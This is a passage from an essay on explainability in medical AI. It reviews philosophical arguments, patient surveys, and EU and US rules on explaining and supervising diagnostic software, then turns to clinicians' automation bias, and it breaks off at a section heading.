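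If S had recently written clearly about a situation like her own, her words would probably be enough to justify a decision without anyone having to explain a model's calculation. Her husband and parents could judge those words using what they knew about her. Most people's messages are likely to be less clear, and the software would still have to interpret them to choose and sort the passages. Marchegiani's example lists signing up as an organ donor as evidence against life support, but somebody can want every possible treatment and still be willing to donate their organs after death. Reading it as a refusal assumes something about what donors generally want, which is the kind of reasoning her design is meant to avoid.

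Her argument is also weaker when there are many small clues and none is clear. A model might combine them better than a distressed relative could, although nobody has shown this. Searching the originals might also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets to the family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. If that person found nothing relevant, S's family would at least know that any prediction about her was based mainly on what other people want.

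## Does respecting a patient's values require an explanation?

Unlike S, the 74-year-old with the lung nodule can ask why the software gave its answer. Some philosophers think the patient can't make a properly informed choice if the doctor doesn't know. Others reply that doctors have always relied on treatments and hunches they couldn't fully explain, and that patients gain more from software with a proven record than from an explanation.

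### The case for an explanation

A doctor who knows that a specialist reads scans better should normally defer to the specialist. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that for the same reason a doctor should normally follow software that is more accurate than any specialist. But doctors should also share decisions with their patients, and Bjerring and Busch think a doctor can't both follow the software and share the decision when nobody knows why the software gave its answer.

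They imagine a patient called Mary. A network trained on millions of records estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, using hundreds of variables whose connection to the disease nobody understands. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and the doctor can only tell her that the network is usually right. In another version of the case, the network ranks her treatments by their chance of success, with the removal of both breasts first. Mary would much rather have hormone treatment. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why hormone treatment ranked so low.

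Without the reason for the ranking, Mary can't fit the advice to her own life. Suppose hormone treatment ranked low because many women stop taking the tablets. If Mary were confident that she would keep taking them, she could sensibly choose them anyway. But if the treatment ranked low because her type of tumour doesn't respond to hormones, keeping up with the tablets would make no difference.

She would also find it hard to challenge. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed a right to contest an AI diagnosis, which Gerdes (2024) discusses in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*. Patients could ask what data about them the system used, what biases it might have, how well it performs, and how much of the decision it made. Telling them only that the clinic uses AI would be too vague, but they couldn't demand so much information that nobody could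 develop medical AI. Gerdes likes the idea but doubts that most patients could judge, for instance, whether a developer had prepared its data well. She thinks this information would be more useful to the experts who assess systems for hospitals.

Bjerring and Busch limit their conclusion. They chose extreme cases, and they acknowledge that some patients don't want to share in decisions. They also accept that a doctor using an opaque system can still treat Mary as a person with values of her own, since she and the doctor can reject its top-ranked treatment. But they object that she would be rejecting it without knowing what counted in its favour.

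### Aspirin, lithium and the doctor's own judgement

The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Treatments with clear explanations have also harmed patients. In the 1960s, a surgeon could clearly explain to a woman with breast cancer why he was removing the breast and much of the tissue around it. In theory, taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

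London would therefore limit each system to the decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate. He considers a general preference for simpler models dangerous, because patients are harmed when the simpler model misses a diagnosis. On his reading of the pneumonia case, the network correctly predicted that patients with asthma died less often under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, deciding who could go home. That is a fair description of the error, but somebody found it first by reading the model, and a trial of sending people home might have revealed it only after some of them had come to harm.

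Bjerring and Busch reply that even when nobody can explain how a drug works, the doctor knows who took part in the trials, how researchers ran them and how large the benefit was. When a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some expert usually does. But a network might rely on a mixture of factors that would mean nothing to anybody, such as education, distance to work, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

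This reply partly fails, because a hospital can run a trial of a network too. The doctor could then tell Mary who took part and how often the network was right about women of her age. But a drug trial produces an average result for a group, while the network gives Mary an individual figure. She may want to know why hers is 92% when her sister's is 20%, and a trial of the network's overall accuracy won't explain the difference.

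London also argues that doctors are opaque. Experienced doctors rely partly on associations they can't put into words, and another doctor with the same facts might decide differently. Gerdes cites Zerilli and colleagues, who conclude that the standard of explanation should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision. This is a good objection to requiring a complete explanation of software's decisions when nobody expects one for a surgeon's.

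The comparison with surgeons is less convincing as a reason to demand no explanation from software. Gerdes points out that a surgeon is answerable for a mistake in a way that software isn't. A patient can also tell the surgeon something new, such as "I had pneumonia in March," and find out whether it changes the advice. The patient can't do this with software that accepts only a scan.

### Is proven reliability enough?

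*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability can come from tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results aren't an accident of how developers built the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma doubt that post hoc explanations alone can justify believing the output, because the program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too and would need its own explanation.

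Believing a prediction is different from being justified in acting on it. In one example, software warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the software, so explaining how it works would not settle their disagreement.

Durán and Jongsma conclude that the threat to a patient's autonomy comes from a lack of choice. They want software to list several suitable treatments instead of one, and doctors to explain what each would mean for the patient. Doctors wouldn't need to explain the algorithm. This is probably the best answer to Bjerring and Busch, because most of what Mary needs to know concerns the operation, the drugs and her life afterwards.

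In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that the list itself may depend on hidden value judgements. A recommendation for chemotherapy might depend on an assumption about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. If the doctor and patient can't find out what was assumed, they can't correct for it, and Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine informed consent. Rosalind McDougall had a similar worry about cancer software that ranks treatments by survival, although the goal of that software was at least known.

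Unlike aspirin, which works the same way every year, a reliable model can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned to predict more serious cancers in people who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the model keeps predicting serious cancers there, and some people have surgery they don't need. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because once a tumour has been removed, nobody can tell that it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the problem. An explanation that listed the patient's postcode might at least have given somebody a reason to investigate.

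### Asking for less than a full explanation

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), Sune Holm (not the Holm who proposed the right to contest) thinks that thorough testing is sometimes enough, but that shared decision-making creates a need for explanation. Good evidence-based medicine combines research with the patient's wishes, so a doctor has to discuss the evidence with the patient, not just have it. Telling the patient that the system is very accurate doesn't help them much in that discussion.

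Holm adds that no prediction, however accurate, can determine what to do, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. This gives the doctor a reason to ask about the patient's values, but the doctor would have the same reason even if everyone understood the model.

Holm defends imperfect explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave and still helps people understand them. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but physicists know when the gas law becomes inaccurate, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map generally doesn't know whether it is accurate for this patient. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of good scientific models. Until they do, his position seems to rule out many opaque systems for the decisions that patients most need to share in making.

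Gerdes asks only that developers test a system on past data and then in a trial at the clinic, and that there be a practical explanation, which need not be complete. How much explanation a patient is owed depends on the stakes. A Danish hospital uses an opaque algorithm to look for osteoarthritis in X-rays of patients whose doctors have referred them for a knee MRI. Patients without osteoarthritis get the MRI straight away, while those with it go to a further consultation, as national guidelines advise. Gerdes thinks a patient who doesn't get the scan needs to know only that the algorithm follows the guidelines and that the hospital monitors it. The radiologist needs to know more, including that the algorithm can't recognise exceptions, such as a patient with a broken leg who may need the MRI despite having osteoarthritis.

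For Mary's operation, Gerdes would require an explanation as well as testing. Her approach works well for the knees but is harder to apply to Mary. An incomplete explanation is useful only if the doctor knows roughly what it leaves out. Otherwise it is misleading, and a misleading explanation does the most damage when the stakes are high, which is when Gerdes requires an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, also doesn't call for an explanation in every case. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

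### Explaining the estimate and explaining the advice

Suppose the patient who is tired of hospitals asks why the software recommends a biopsy. If the hospital has set the alert level at 20%, the software recommends one because the model's estimate of 25% is above that level. The doctor can say this without looking inside the network. Even if the doctor could also establish that the estimate came from the nodule's size, its ragged edge and the patient's years of smoking, the alert level would be the more useful explanation for a patient whose own threshold is 40%.

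An opaque network therefore does little to prevent software from respecting the patient's values if the software calculates a probability and then applies a cut-off. The obstacle is greater when a single model produces advice directly from the case, as a language model can, because there may be no cut-off to report. An explanation can sometimes reveal the priority behind such advice. If the model writes that missing an early cancer would be the worst outcome, the patient can reply that three months of hospital visits would be worse. But models' explanations often leave out things that influenced the advice, so a priority may have shaped the advice even if the explanation doesn't mention one.

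Asking what the software is designed to achieve can be just as revealing. Mary's network ranks treatments by their chance of "success", and the developer could tell her doctor in a sentence whether "success" means anything more than being alive in five years.

Even an accurate explanation can draw patients away from their own priorities. The patient who is tired of hospitals sees the nodule marked in red on a heat map, hears that ragged edges are typical of cancer, and agrees to the biopsy. The 25% estimate already takes the ragged edge into account, so the explanation shouldn't raise it, but cancer may now feel much more likely to the patient. In the experiment with photographs of moles, written explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. That experiment didn't involve treatment choices, so the effect on a decision like this one is uncertain.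 A doctor could guard against this effect by asking what the patient wants before going through the reasons, and by adding that about three in four nodules like this one are harmless.

Ranked lists can steer patients too, but Gerdes argues in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* that they can also protect autonomy. A patient with an unsorted list might have to compare treatments two at a time, making six comparisons for four treatments, and might give up. She describes XDECIDE, a system for cancer care in which experts discuss the software's ranking before the patient and oncologist receive a report. The patient and oncologist can then each suggest a preferred treatment. A heading such as "ranked by five-year survival" would keep most of the convenience while showing patients whose goal produced the order.

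Requiring explanations can also reduce accuracy. If 250 of 1,000 people with nodules have cancer, an opaque model might miss 20 of the cancers and a readable one 30, with the same number of needless biopsies. Insisting on the readable model would then delay ten diagnoses. The patient whose brother died of lung cancer would probably object. The other patient might accept a slightly higher risk to be able to check that the model hadn't mistaken an old scar for something new. Neither is likely to get the choice, because a hospital normally buys one model for everybody. A rule that every model must be explainable would therefore itself impose a value judgement.

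The loss in performance may be close to zero, as it was on average for the ten main findings in the chest X-ray model that scores an image in squares. A hospital should measure the loss before assuming that it has to choose.

### What patients prefer

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to the British public in 2019. They held two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 people who roughly matched the population of England. The jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing four situations. In each, they chose between three imaginary systems:

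| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won, not the order in which the balls came out. Jurors wanted explanations more in recruitment and criminal justice, partly so people could improve their prospects or challenge a biased decision.

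This is good evidence against assuming that patients always put explanation first. But nearly everyone with a stroke wants the right diagnosis, and nearly everyone who needs a kidney wants a good match. The jurors didn't consider a choice like Mary's, in which patients want different things. Their votes are therefore better evidence of how people would want software to estimate the chance of cancer than of how they would want it to recommend a biopsy. Van der Veer and colleagues also designed the systems so that more explanation always meant less accuracy, which isn't always true in practice. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found a similar result across several uses of AI, but it also told participants that interpretability and accuracy often conflict.

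The results of more recent surveys are less clear-cut. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. The patients generally supported using AI but preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead decisions. They were not a random sample and, unlike the jurors, hadn't spent days hearing evidence.

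Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash, and asked them to choose one visit from each pair. Performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, training data that represented the US population added 11.9, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1. The visits didn't differ in whether the patient would get an explanation, so the survey can't show how much people would have given up for one.

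These studies report a wish for a responsible doctor more consistently than a wish for an explanation. In a Danish survey that Gerdes cites, people's top priority was for doctors to remain responsible for treatment, followed by explainability. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads heart tracings. The clinicians were unsure whether patients wanted explainable AI, but agreed that patients wanted accurate systems and a clinician answerable for the outcome.

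### Should patients be told that AI was used?

A patient can't ask about software without knowing it played a part. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a focus-group study, wanted to be told before anyone used AI in their care. They thought consent was particularly important when the stakes were high.

Patients differ in how much they care about an explanation. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient compared the doctor to a plumber and said, "I don't ask what tool he uses." Another wanted to be told if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* (2026) reports a similar split. A carer said that an explanation from the doctor would win their trust, while some participants felt no need to know because they assumed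 the National Health Service would use only properly tested tools. Relying on that assumption is reasonable only if the tools have been properly tested.

Doctors also disagree. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (2026), ten said that patients should be informed and able to consent. Five thought this was unnecessary if a radiologist reviewed the result, since patients don't usually hear about the other software that processes their scans.

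Consent to treatment normally requires telling the patient whatever would matter to their choice. A patient doesn't need to hear about a program that sharpens an image, but the 74-year-old should hear about the model, because its estimate may lead to a needle in the chest and patients differ in how far they would trust it. Saying only that AI was involved would not help much. Bracic and colleagues suggest that features such as a system's performance and training data may also need to be disclosed if they affect patients' choices, and in their survey both did.

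The conversation could be as short as the doctor saying, "A program estimated the chance of cancer at about one in four. I've looked at the scan and I agree. We usually suggest a biopsy above one in five, but that's a general rule and you may see it differently." Patients who don't want the details can decline them, but only if someone has offered them.

### Who needs to know what

People ask for explanations for different reasons, and they need different information:

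| Person and purpose | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| A patient choosing a treatment | The options, the likely benefits and harms of each, and the goal or cut-off behind the recommendation |
| A patient who doubts the result | What data the software used, its accuracy for similar people, its known biases, and how far the doctor relied on it |
| A clinician deciding whether to accept an output | What the system has been shown to do well, when it fails, and which inputs might contain a mistake |
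| A developer or hospital deciding whether to use a system | What it predicts, its errors in each group of patients, and what seems to drive its answers across thousands of cases |
| Somebody investigating an injury | Which version ran, what data it received, what it recommended, and what the clinician did next |

Most of this information comes from tests, records and the people who designed the system. An explanation of how the network works is most useful to clinicians and developers, who are also better able than patients to notice when it makes no medical sense.

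Patients will still ask, "Why is my risk so high?" Sometimes nobody knows, and the doctor can only say how often the model has been right about similar people. The 74-year-old could reasonably accept that, because another scan in a few months would provide a further check. Mary has more reason to ask for evidence that doesn't come from the network before she agrees to lose both breasts. That evidence could be a trial comparing the operation with hormone treatment in women with her type of cancer.

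## What does the law require to be explained and supervised?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States gives patients a general right to learn why a model estimated their chance of cancer at 25%. Most legal duties fall on developers and hospitals, and most concern the system as a whole, including what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. European data-protection law also requires explanations of some individual decisions, but mainly those made by software alone. Very few rules require anyone to disclose value judgements, such as the level of risk at which software recommends a biopsy.

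### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use as sensitive, as it does for recruitment and policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that an outside body must assess under a law listed in Annex I. One of these laws is the medical-device regulation, which generally requires outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the lung nodule model is high-risk through Annex I.

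Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. For the nodule model, the user is the hospital. The system's instructions for use must describe its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so it is unclear whether a developer whose network produces no explanations must add them.

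Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system. Hospitals must give this job to people with suitable training and authority. A radiologist could have all these abilities without knowing whether the model had responded to a ragged edge or an old scar, and might still miss its mistakes.

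These duties don't yet apply to the nodule model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products in Annex I. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards on how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

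A developer that puts a model on the EU market before the start date can keep selling it under the old rules until the developer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they start. By August 2027, it must identify where product laws, including the medical-device rules, already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the matching duties for those products, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Until August 2028, the nodule model's developer mainly has to follow the medical-device regulation, which already requires instructions covering the software's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

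### Do European patients gain a right to an explanation?

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) makes the common claim that the AI Act requires anyone using a high-risk system to give the people affected a clear and meaningful explanation. Her example is a patient whose scan shows a lung nodule that software rates as 87% likely to be cancer. The patient asks why the software gave that rating, and the radiologist can't tell her.

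Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software, including software that assesses a nodule on a scan, is high-risk through Annex I instead, so the right doesn't cover Ankolekar's patient or the 74-year-old.

Annex III does list a few medical uses, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, helps public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, or sets the price of health insurance. Someone whom software placed at the back of an emergency queue could therefore have a right under Article 86 that a patient facing a lung biopsy lacks. The emergency software may also be a medical device, but its listing in Annex III should be enough for Article 86 to apply.

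Even these patients probably can't use the right yet. The European Union didn't postpone Article 86, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only Annex III systems that are classed as high-risk, and the rule that classes them that way doesn't apply until December 2027.

When the right becomes usable, it will let patients learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. In the emergency department, the hospital might say that the software gave the patient low priority because of a normal pulse and mild pain, and that a nurse agreed. It wouldn't have to trace the calculation inside the network. The Act doesn't specify whether the main elements include a cut-off, such as the score at which a patient moves up the queue.

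The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them also applies only to Annex III systems. The Act would therefore not require a hospital to tell a patient that it had used the nodule model. But since August 2026, companies that offer chatbots have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

### Decisions made by software alone

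The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to software that processes personal data, whether or not the AI Act calls it high-risk. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If such a decision relies on health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in a substantial public interest. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

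The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had told the truth.

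The CJEU ruled that the agency had to explain, briefly and in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

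The judgment comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation. It also favours counterfactuals. These are easy to produce for a credit score based on a few factors, but an altered scan may differ from the original in several features at once. The judgment leaves open what a hospital should do if nobody can tell which feature mattered.

Most patients face an earlier obstacle because a doctor, rather than software alone, normally makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation.

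An earlier judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, may help some patients. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. A patient could argue that a hospital draws strongly on the 25% estimate if its doctors almost always follow the software. The argument is reasonable, but the SCHUFA case concerned contracts, and a court might treat a doctor's review differently. The patient would also need evidence of how often the doctors disagreed with the software.

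### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
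- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, isn't legally binding. To meet the last condition, it recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what data they used. The software should also give the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software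 is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects. A program reads the written findings of a mammogram along with the patient's record, then lists options for follow-up. The developer says it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and reports the program's overall performance. The program still fails the last condition because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, whether the developer tested it on separate data that included patients like theirs, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

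The FDA asks for information about both the system and the individual recommendation. A list of SHAP credits might supply the key variables. The agency says some developers may need to test whether doctors can use the information, but it doesn't ask developers to show that such a list is faithful to the model. A developer could probably meet this part of the guidance with a clear list that misdescribes the model.

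Language models also make it unclear whether "the basis" of a recommendation means what produced it or what justifies it. In another FDA example, software matches a kidney patient's details to a treatment guideline and shows the doctor how they match. The guideline both produces and justifies the recommendation, whereas a language model's citation of the same guideline might only justify its answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. The FDA has separately consulted on generative AI devices.

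Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it shows the basis for its alerts. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk products.

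The exemption also gives developers a reason to offer several treatments, as Durán and Jongsma wanted. Software that lists options can qualify, even if it ranks them. Software that gives a single recommendation normally can't, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the FDA's example of a ranked list of cancer drugs, the doctor also sees the basis for the ranking, and so could learn that the software ranks drugs by survival. But the agency's stated concern is the doctor's independent judgement, and it doesn't ask developers to base the ranking on the patient's priorities.

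The FDA regulates software that still counts as a medical device. For software that helps diagnose suspected cancers on scans, federal rules require labelling that covers the intended patients, the inputs and outputs, the limitations and the test results, but they don't require the software to explain each result. Developers of software that works from written records can sometimes avoid FDA review by giving doctors enough information to check its advice, but no explanation would exempt a model that analyses images.

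### Information in American health records

Another federal rule, which is about to disappear, covers predictive tools that come with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 developers have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. This information, known in the industry as a model card, includes who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from, its performance and its known risks.

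A model card can reveal a poor choice of goal, because the required information includes what the tool's output represents, but it doesn't explain an individual patient's score. In the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, health systems used a score that predicted the cost of care to find the sickest patients. They might have questioned that use if they had read on a model card what the score predicted.

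ONC's HTI-5 rule removes the model-card requirement. The original proposal would have eliminated 34 of the 60 certification requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule eliminates only 14, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that model cards are still among the cuts. The $1.55B is the expected savings from the whole rule, not just from removing model cards.

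ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on 28 October. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December 2026, and some parts start on 1 January 2027. As of early December, the old requirement is still in force but has only weeks left. After that, hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software, though a small clinic may have trouble persuading a large supplier to provide it.

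### State laws on disclosure and insurance

Some American states require doctors or hospitals to tell patients about some uses of AI. Texas's SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, requires messages about a patient's health written by generative AI to include a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for reaching a person. This doesn't apply if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message first.

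These laws require that patients be told AI was involved, which at least lets them ask about it. They don't require the doctor to explain how accurate the software is or why it gave its answer.

Insurers face stricter rules in some states. Under California's SB 1120, also in effect since January 2025, an insurer can't let AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. AI tools used in the review must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas adopted a similar limit on automated denials in 2025.

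California already required insurers to give their reasons for a denial and the criteria or guidelines they had used. This requirement comes closer than most to revealing a value judgement. If an insurer refused to cover growth hormone for the short 14-year-old, the parents could see the height or hormone level it had set as its limit and dispute it. They still might not learn why the insurer chose that limit or how much cost had influenced the choice.

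### What each rule asks for

| Rule | Explanation of the system | Explanation of the single decision | Explanation of the values behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for the hospital | Help with interpreting outputs, but no clear duty to give reasons for each | Only the system's intended purpose |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for a person to supervise it | The supervisor must be able to interpret and reject the output | No |
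| AI Act, Article 86 | The role it played | The main elements, for Annex III uses only | Unclear |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles applied | Yes, if software in effect made the decision | Probably a cut-off, but not the reasons for choosing it |
| US exemption for decision support | Yes, for the clinician | The basis for the recommendation | Sometimes the basis for a ranking |
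| US health-record rule, until its removal | Yes, for users of the record software | No | Only the purpose and what the output represents |
| Texas and California disclosure laws | Only that AI was used | No | No |
| California insurance law | No explanation owed to the patient | Reasons for a denial | The criteria used |

The entry for a cut-off under the GDPR is an inference from the judgment. If software recommends a biopsy above 20%, that cut-off is part of the procedure that produced the recommendation, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

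### The lung nodule in Europe and America

If the 74-year-old were treated at a hospital in Germany, they could ask for a copy of the personal data the hospital holds, which would probably include the 25% estimate. But if a radiologist had examined the scan and decided independently, neither the AI Act nor the GDPR would give the patient a right to know why the model produced that figure.

The patient would have a stronger claim if the hospital booked a biopsy for everyone whose estimated risk was above 20% and the radiologist only signed the forms. The hospital might then have to tell the patient that software had analysed the scan, that it books a biopsy above 20%, and what sort of change would have brought the estimate below that level. A patient who would rather wait unless the risk was above 40% could use that information to object. From August 2028, the radiologist should also receive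 the information that Article 13 requires, unless the software is an older model that the new duties don't yet cover.

At a hospital in Texas, the nodule model would be a medical device because it analyses a scan. The FDA says that software for determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule doesn't qualify for the exemption. The radiologist would get labelling that describes how the software was tested and what its limits are. The doctor would have to tell the patient about the use of AI in the diagnosis, but the rules described here wouldn't require the doctor to explain the 25% to the patient.

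The result could be different if the radiologist measured the nodule and a separate program calculated the risk from the written report and the patient's age and years of smoking. That program might qualify for the exemption, because the FDA treats a radiologist's report as medical information, not as an image. Its developer would have to let the doctor review the basis for its advice, including the main facts behind the estimate. The program also couldn't safely show "biopsy" as the only option, since waiting is reasonable too. If it listed both and put biopsy first, the doctor should be able to see what the ranking was based on, but the developer wouldn't have to change the order for a patient who is tired of hospitals.

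## Can a clinician's review keep such a system in check?

Whether the 74-year-old goes to a hospital in Germany or Texas, a radiologist reviews the software's recommendation before any biopsy. To stop a bad recommendation, the radiologist needs time to look at the case properly, information that doesn't come from the software, the skill to notice mistakes, and the authority to refuse the advice. Putting a clinician's name on the form doesn't guarantee any of these. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists similar requirements and adds knowledge of the system and a practical way to intervene.

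### Noticing that the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion (described in Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

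The researchers had made up the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answers, and real products are wrong much less often. The figures therefore show that experts can be misled, but they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with taking advice in general than with machines.

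Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result raises a concern about any plan in which clinicians look hardest at what the software flags.

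Physicians are vulnerable to wrong advice from language models too. The 2025 trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received advice without these errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

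According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Half the cases also contained no planted error, so the average gap probably understates the effect on a physician who read a wrong answer. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

### Information from somewhere else

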